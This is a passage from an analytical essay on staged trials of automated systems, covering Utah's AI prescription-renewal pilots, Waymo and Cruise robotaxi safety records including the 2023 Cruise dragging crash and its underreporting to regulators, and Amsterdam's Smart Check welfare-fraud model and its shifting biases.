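There is a good case for trying this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. For someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect check may be much better than going without them. But the pilot has yet to show how many such people it helps. About three months after launch, officials acknowledged in an update on the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that they had no robust evidence of benefits, because they had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

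### 250 patients or 250 requests?

The signed agreement lets doctors stop checking renewals in advance after the first 250 patients, whatever medicines those patients take. It contains no separate count for each class of drug, although Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar description.

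Nolla's pilot also has three stages (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). Nolla's thresholds in the table come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The table's last column applies the rule of three to a record with no errors.

| Pilot | Patients | When doctors check | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean record |
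|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Doctronic | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every renewal | 0.24%, counting all 1,250 |
| Doctronic | Everyone later | Afterwards, for 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the sample |
| Nolla | First 100 | Before the AI's prescription is final | 3% |
| Nolla | Up to the 500th | Afterwards | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
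| Nolla | Everyone later | Afterwards, for a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, so the version of Doctronic's threshold that requires 250 decisions in each class would mean at least 2,250 checks. Under the version that requires only 250 patients in total, doctors could check many prescriptions for blood pressure tablets and very few for blood thinners. If only 20 of the patients take blood thinners and the AI makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 14%.

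Because some patients renew several medicines, the AI will make more than 250 decisions, but decisions about the same patient are not independent. If the AI fails to find out that a woman renewing three prescriptions has kidney disease, it may be wrong about all three.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set required scores. The state has been more cautious than the count alone would require. In April 2026 officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before doctors stop checking renewals in advance, and seven months after launch doctors were still checking every one. Unless the state defines "consistent safety", outsiders can't tell which results would stop the pilot from advancing.

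The next stage may also be weaker than the contract suggests. The contract requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases at that stage.

### Where 91% and 97% come from

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Secondary accounts have since given agreement rates of both 91% and 97%, and Fierce Healthcare explains the difference. When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor reviewing the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

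For every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor approved 91, the second approved six of the other nine, and neither approved the remaining three. A second review could only raise the approval rate, because the second doctor did not see the 91 renewals that had already passed. If the second doctor had reviewed those too and approved 91% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 of the 100.

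The 91% is therefore the better guide to how often a doctor would accept the AI's decision. In Doctronic's favour, doctors often disagree with each other about such cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

Neither percentage covers the cases that the AI escalated for clinical reasons. Doctors judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If we treat all the escalations as clinical, and assume that doctors would have renewed whenever they called the AI overly cautious, the AI and the doctors agreed in about 85% of all cases. A program that renewed every prescription would have agreed with the doctors in about 74%. Most requests are reasonable, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the AI catches the few dangerous ones.

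The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A stricter test would use independent doctors and have them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the state's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

Doctronic may also change the system that produced these results. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The system might then also approve some renewals that doctors thought it was right to escalate. If Doctronic makes this change, the state should restart the count of 250 patients, because the earlier results came from a more cautious system.

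### The data that journalists obtained

On 22 October 2026 the Utah public radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. The 72% in the state's report presumably covers only requests that reached a medical assessment. Other patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a medicine that was not on the list or given up. The service will therefore save doctors much less work than the 72% figure implies.

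Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, so if all 13 were among them, the rate of such cases was above 2%. The limits in the table do not apply because this is not a clean record.

While doctors check each renewal in advance, they can stop the unsafe ones. Suppose the AI later handles 1,000 renewals a month, gets 2% of them wrong, and doctors review a tenth afterwards. They would find about two of the 20 mistakes, and by then those patients might already have taken the medicine. Some of the mistakes would be harmless. In its early update, the state reported that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its AI and its doctors and rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to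 misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's figures, and 10 volunteer clinicians were still working on it in November. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state brought in outside evaluators when it announced new health pilots in October. Appointing them before the first patient would have been better, because they could have helped decide what to record.

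### Errors that a reviewing doctor cannot recognise

Doctors used the information that the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to gather something important, the doctor might not know it either and would then agree with a bad decision.

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received. According to the office's memorandum, it does not reliably show blood test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a specialist's note from last month stopping the drug. A woman taking an antidepressant might not mention that another doctor has since diagnosed her with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug unsuitable. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who made the same point in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

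If reviewers can recognise only one in ten errors of this kind, a clean record for 250 patients puts an upper limit of 12% on the true rate of these errors, rather than 1.2%. The record sets no limit if reviewers can recognise none.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these options and record why patients decline them. It argued mainly that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. Covering doctors approve queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists give a 30-day emergency supply based on their own records. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a patient's full history matters most in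 long-term illness.

The office also argued, less convincingly, that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But elsewhere in the memorandum it named kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for patients on blood thinners. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug also on the list, needs blood tests for safe use.

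Other harms appear only after the review. A patient on a blood thinner may develop a stomach ulcer halfway through a 90-day supply, and the drug can make the bleeding dangerous. Slow kidney failure could go unnoticed through several renewals that each look reasonable. The agreement reduces this danger by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. It also requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes, but only those it learns of. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may have no reason to tell the company that renewed the prescription two months earlier, so a report of no adverse events is weak evidence of safety.

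The state could learn much more by choosing a random sample of patients whose renewals the AI approved and inviting them to a full appointment with blood tests. If doctors would have treated 10 of 200 patients differently, the AI would have missed something in 5% of cases, even if every reviewer had agreed with it. Following the same patients for six months would show whether any came to harm.

### The medical board asks the state to stop

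The Utah Medical Licensing Board, whose members include doctors and physician assistants, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The 11 members who signed argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

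The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, and invited its members to help review the results.

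The reply was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, when doctors could still block a bad renewal. It did not answer the board's objection to the later stages, because the pilot is meant to remove that protection. The board described how doctors ought to handle refills, but busy clinics don't always handle them that way. To settle the disagreement, the state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, which the agreement does not require.

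In response to the board's objections, the state set up a joint working group with the board, and officials removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The office also proposed extra questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and a doctor's appointment after about 90 days. These changes were sensible, but the board could have suggested them before launch if anyone had consulted it.

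In its slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals and raises the idea of licensing AI somewhat like a physician, after a monitored "digital residency". A residency of 250 patients would be very short, since a family doctor who sees 20 patients a day reaches that number in less than three weeks. Renewing prescriptions is a much narrower job than a doctor's, but the more tasks a company adds, the less those 250 patients can show. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more about this kind of expansion.

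### Nolla's AI has to recognise the illness

Doctronic renews prescriptions for conditions that a clinician has already diagnosed, but Nolla's AI has to decide whether a new patient has acne. Because this task is harder, the state limits the AI to safer drugs, a short list of topical treatments. At launch, doctors still had to review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

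The first 100 patients may not include anyone with an unusual condition. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a more serious illness that looks like acne. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. Doctors could approve every decision in the first stage without learning how the AI handles such a patient.

Acne treatments can also take weeks or months to work. If 100 people sign up in the first week, doctors will have checked all the prescriptions before anybody knows whether the treatments helped. Adding a minimum waiting time to the count would let the results of one stage inform the decision about the next.

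### What patients are told, what they pay and whom they can sue

Before Doctronic's AI discusses a renewal, the company must identify itself, tell patients they are dealing with generative AI, and explain how it will use their data and how they can complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this before continuing. In its plan, the company also promises to notify patients of the programme, obtain their consent and let them ask for a doctor at any point.

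This is more than most patients hear about how a clinic processes refills. But the required disclosures do not include how often doctors have disagreed with the AI, which records it cannot see, or whether a doctor will check the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The last omission matters most in a staged trial, because patients treated a year apart may read the same notice but face quite different risks.

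Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Medical Economics reports that the company says this fee covers checking the patient's identity and retrieving medical records, and that patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit. But the signed agreement requires Doctronic to pay for identity checks itself and not charge users for them. Unless the state has since amended that term, the company's explanation appears to conflict with the agreement.

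The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service made that right much less useful. When the office examined them in May, the terms said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, denied that any doctor-patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among the improvements. Nolla's agreement goes further and forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI. Nolla also had to submit its terms for review before launch.

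Even with better terms, a patient's legal protection would be uncertain. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello points out that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind such a system has the same legal responsibility as a doctor. The agreement also excuses Doctronic's AI from the usual duty to keep a patient's medical record and give her access to it. Doctronic promises to log every step of the AI's decisions, but a patient who suspects a mistake may need a lawyer's help to see the log.

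## Robotaxis: permits, miles and the move to new cities

California requires a company to log a certain number of miles before it can take the human driver out of a taxi, much as Utah requires a certain number of patients before it reduces supervision by doctors. Robotaxis have driven much further than a small trial could, and companies must report their crashes to the government. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how often robotaxis injure people, but less about failures that do not end in a crash.

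### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three steps. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then with nobody at the wheel, and finally applies to deploy them for public use. To run a taxi service, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise, owned by General Motors, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022.

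The DMV finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must report more about collisions and disclose how far their vehicles travel. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the commission's separate rules for robotaxis have not changed.

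The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Human-driven cars are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates, so an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, a robotaxi with a clean record over that distance could still have an injury crash rate 16 times the human average. In the first phase, the safety driver may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. Regulators therefore have to base the permit decision mostly on the safety case, which the company writes.

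### How many miles would prove that a robotaxi is safe?

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a case, the rule of three gives the distance that a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher:

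3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

Proving that robotaxis are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If their death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are more common, so demonstrating the same difference in injury rates would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving before release. They recommended simulations and other tests, then pilots and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

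By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but theirs assumed no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo's software was not to blame, but the human death rate includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and each further death would add roughly 140 million.

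The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparisons cover only city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge fatalities. In its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but a simulation tests only the situations its designers include.

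Waymo covered this distance only by carrying the public. The Verge Today reported that it had about 3,000 vehicles in ten cities in 2026 and was driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. A small trial stage could not have produced that evidence. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing the cars early might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes by an immature system could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

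### Waymo's injury record

There have now been enough injuries to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The table shows the cars' crashes to June 2026, regardless of fault, and the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures in the first two rows come from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
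|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

The latest of Waymo's peer-reviewed comparisons by crash type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes in a review of such studies that the largest reduction in that comparison was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. An earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found an injury crash rate 80% below the human one. The reduction was about the same at 38 times that mileage, so the early result held up in this respect.

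Comparisons of robotaxi and human safety depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers use police records and traffic estimates from the same counties, give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also adjusted for the hour and the day in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They calculated that people driving in the same mix of places and times as Waymo would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver.

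These adjustments make Waymo look better, but its advantage doesn't depend on them. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77. If we divide the benchmark by 1.71, the largest correction in that study, and remove the allowance for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls to about 1.5, and Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough for a reasonable driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco it had only 35% fewer reportable crashes, and in Austin its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin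 sample was small. There were only 64 driverless crashes in total, so the figures for single cities are much less certain than the overall result.

The institute could not calculate rates for any other company, because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes, but outsiders could not judge that number without knowing how far its cars had driven. California's new mileage rule should fix this for companies operating there. The institute warns that the federal data are still not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

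The average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. It braked from about 17 miles an hour to about 6 before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries. A careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school, though few people could have braked as quickly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation.

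### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash that followed from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The robotaxi's software predicted that the woman would be out of the way before the car arrived, and the car accelerated from about 5 to 13 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could bring them together, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and the Nissan's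 driver fled.

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It sent the command to brake about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped.

The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to make crashes safer. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the car showed her lower legs throughout. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. The woman suffered severe injuries.

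Cruise's consultants found no hardware or software fault. The engineers had designed a response to ordinary collisions that was dangerous when somebody was under the car. Cruise staff later used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a crash. But the consultants concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

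This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Those miles were decent evidence of how often the cars hit people, but not of what a car would do afterwards, because none had hit anyone before. Cruise could have studied that on a closed track with dummies, including one under the car. It could also have made the car wait for a remote assistant after any collision that might involve a person. Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move again so quickly. He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

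### What Cruise did not tell regulators

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including senior managers and people who were about to brief officials.

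In meetings with the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole crash. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw only a shorter video that left out the dragging. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had not mentioned the Nissan.

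Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. It included the dragging in the third, on 2 November, and recalled 950 vehicles the same day. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* (2024). That admission makes it hard to attribute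 the omissions only to bad internet connections and poor judgement.

Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city and laid off 24% of its workforce, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The crash shows how a stage gate can fail even when a company's staff recognise the danger. Cruise's remote assistants saw and heard the collision almost immediately, yet its cars kept driving for another three weeks, still designed to pull over in the same way. If the DMV had known about the dragging on 3 October, it could have stopped the cars that day. A company has most to lose from reporting a failure when it is hoping to expand, as Cruise was. Regulators could rely less on companies' honesty by requiring them to hand over the complete recording of every injury crash within hours. Employees would then not have to decide which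 part of the video to show or whether to mention what it contained.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its stop sign is out and its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Between August and November 2025, Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times. At least five of these violations came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a formal recall in December, which meant another software update, but the district recorded more violations afterwards. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

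None of those 19 incidents injured anyone, so Waymo's injury statistics did not show that its cars were passing buses illegally. The district found out because its buses carry cameras. A city without them might have had the same problem and not known.

A much smaller stage could have caught this failure if someone had planned to test for it. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in ten, 29 staged encounters with a hired bus give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Driving more ordinary miles is a less efficient way to find the problem, because school buses pick up children for only a few hours on school days.

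Waymo could have tested its fix in the same way before relying on it. Violations on the road had been occurring about 1.4 times a week. At that rate, a little over two weeks of term without one, not counting the Christmas holidays, would have been good evidence that the fix had helped, though not that it had solved the problem.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

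Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and reported that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for a response.

A trial with ten cars would almost certainly have missed this. Suppose a team of assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If the ten cars send five, each request gets a quick answer, and the trial shows that the system works. If a larger fleet sends 100, the queue grows by 60 every minute, even though each car and each assistant performs as before.

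Waymo could have discovered the problem without a full-size fleet, though, by sending its assistants many simulated requests at once and measuring how long they took to answer. There had also been a warning in the same city in August 2023, when a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped and clogged streets in the North Beach district. The cause was different, but the incident showed that one shared weakness can stop many cars at once.

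Staged encounters with a single car could have exposed the school bus problem, but finding the power cut problem required testing the whole service. A company that had only added cars gradually and watched its injury rate would have had little warning of either.

Waymo's growth makes such preparation more urgent. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. That increase is roughly as many miles as it drove in the four years that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied. Waymo's published comparisons cover five areas, none of which gets much snow, so they are less informative about colder cities.

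### Who agreed to share the road?

A Waymo passenger can choose to call another taxi instead. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no such choice, and neither did the woman whom the Cruise car dragged. People outside the cars may well benefit, since Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. But nobody had that evidence when the first driverless taxis arrived, and a company whose cars turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers would have put the same people at risk without asking them.

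No city could ask every pedestrian for consent. Van de Poel's alternative is approval by a democratically legitimate body, but that leaves open which body. San Francisco's officials strongly objected to a rapid expansion, saying that robotaxis blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department had logged more than 50 such incidents in 2023. But California issues the permits, and the city has no veto. On 10 August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

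About a week later, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Another crash, less than two months after the vote, ended Cruise's service.

One reasonable argument for leaving the decision to the state is that if every city could ban robotaxis, local opposition might keep out cars that prevent injuries. Waymo's record suggests that this would have been a real loss. But the governor appoints the commissioners, while San Francisco's residents had to live with the experiment, and its firefighters had evidence that does not appear in crash statistics. The state could have approved the service and still capped the number of cars until each company had shown that its cars could stay out of the way of fire crews. The DMV's new power to limit fleets and locations makes such a compromise easier.

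Austin's school district had even less influence. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Texas law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars, so the city could not impose the restriction either. The district was responsible for getting the children to school but had no power to refuse, on their behalf, a risk they could not consent to themselves.

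## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a pilot that ended the project

Amsterdam's welfare recipients had no more power to refuse a trial than Austin's school district. A council representing them asked the city not to test an AI system on them, but the city went ahead. Within months, the city ended the project because of what the test found.

The system, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for officials to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and later gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives more technical detail.

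Officials knew how badly such a system could fail. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated purpose was to protect applicants from debt, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

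### How Smart Check scored an application

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening from caseworkers.

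Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what produced a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, but that doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If migrants tend to have lived at more addresses, for example, a model that counts addresses will affect them more.

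The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its data covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. The city admitted that deciding which cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective. If officials had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would have learned the same bias.

### Which applicants the first model wrongly flagged

Whether a model is fair depends on what you count. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

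| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applications to deserve investigation. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot score both groups equally on every measure.

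The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted every group to share the burden of unnecessary investigations equally. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

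The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

### How the city corrected the model

To correct the bias by nationality, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 50 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The scientists can count each Western applicant who deserved investigation as 1.1 cases and each such non-Western applicant as about 0.92, which makes 55 in each group. They adjust the weights of the other applicants in the opposite direction. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether somebody deserves investigation, so the model is less likely to rely on characteristics that correlate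 with nationality.

This worked on past applications. Western and non-Western applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the data scientists had corrected only for nationality, and men remained at a disadvantage. Parents who cared for children full-time had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it hadn't included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

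### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The pilot lasted about three months, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have, though the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were about as likely as theirs to be justified. Lighthouse Reports gives no exact figures for either result. As a rough guide, caseworkers usually flagged about 7% of people, which would be 112 of 1,600. If more than half of those 112 had done nothing wrong, caseworkers would have wrongly flagged more than 56 people, and the model probably wrongly flagged even more.

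The bias had also reversed:

| Who did the screening | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants | Men |
| Corrected model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

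Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the city was comparing the model with how caseworkers had treated earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot. It could have avoided this by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers, much as Penda randomly divided its clinicians in Nairobi.

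### Why the correction failed on new applicants

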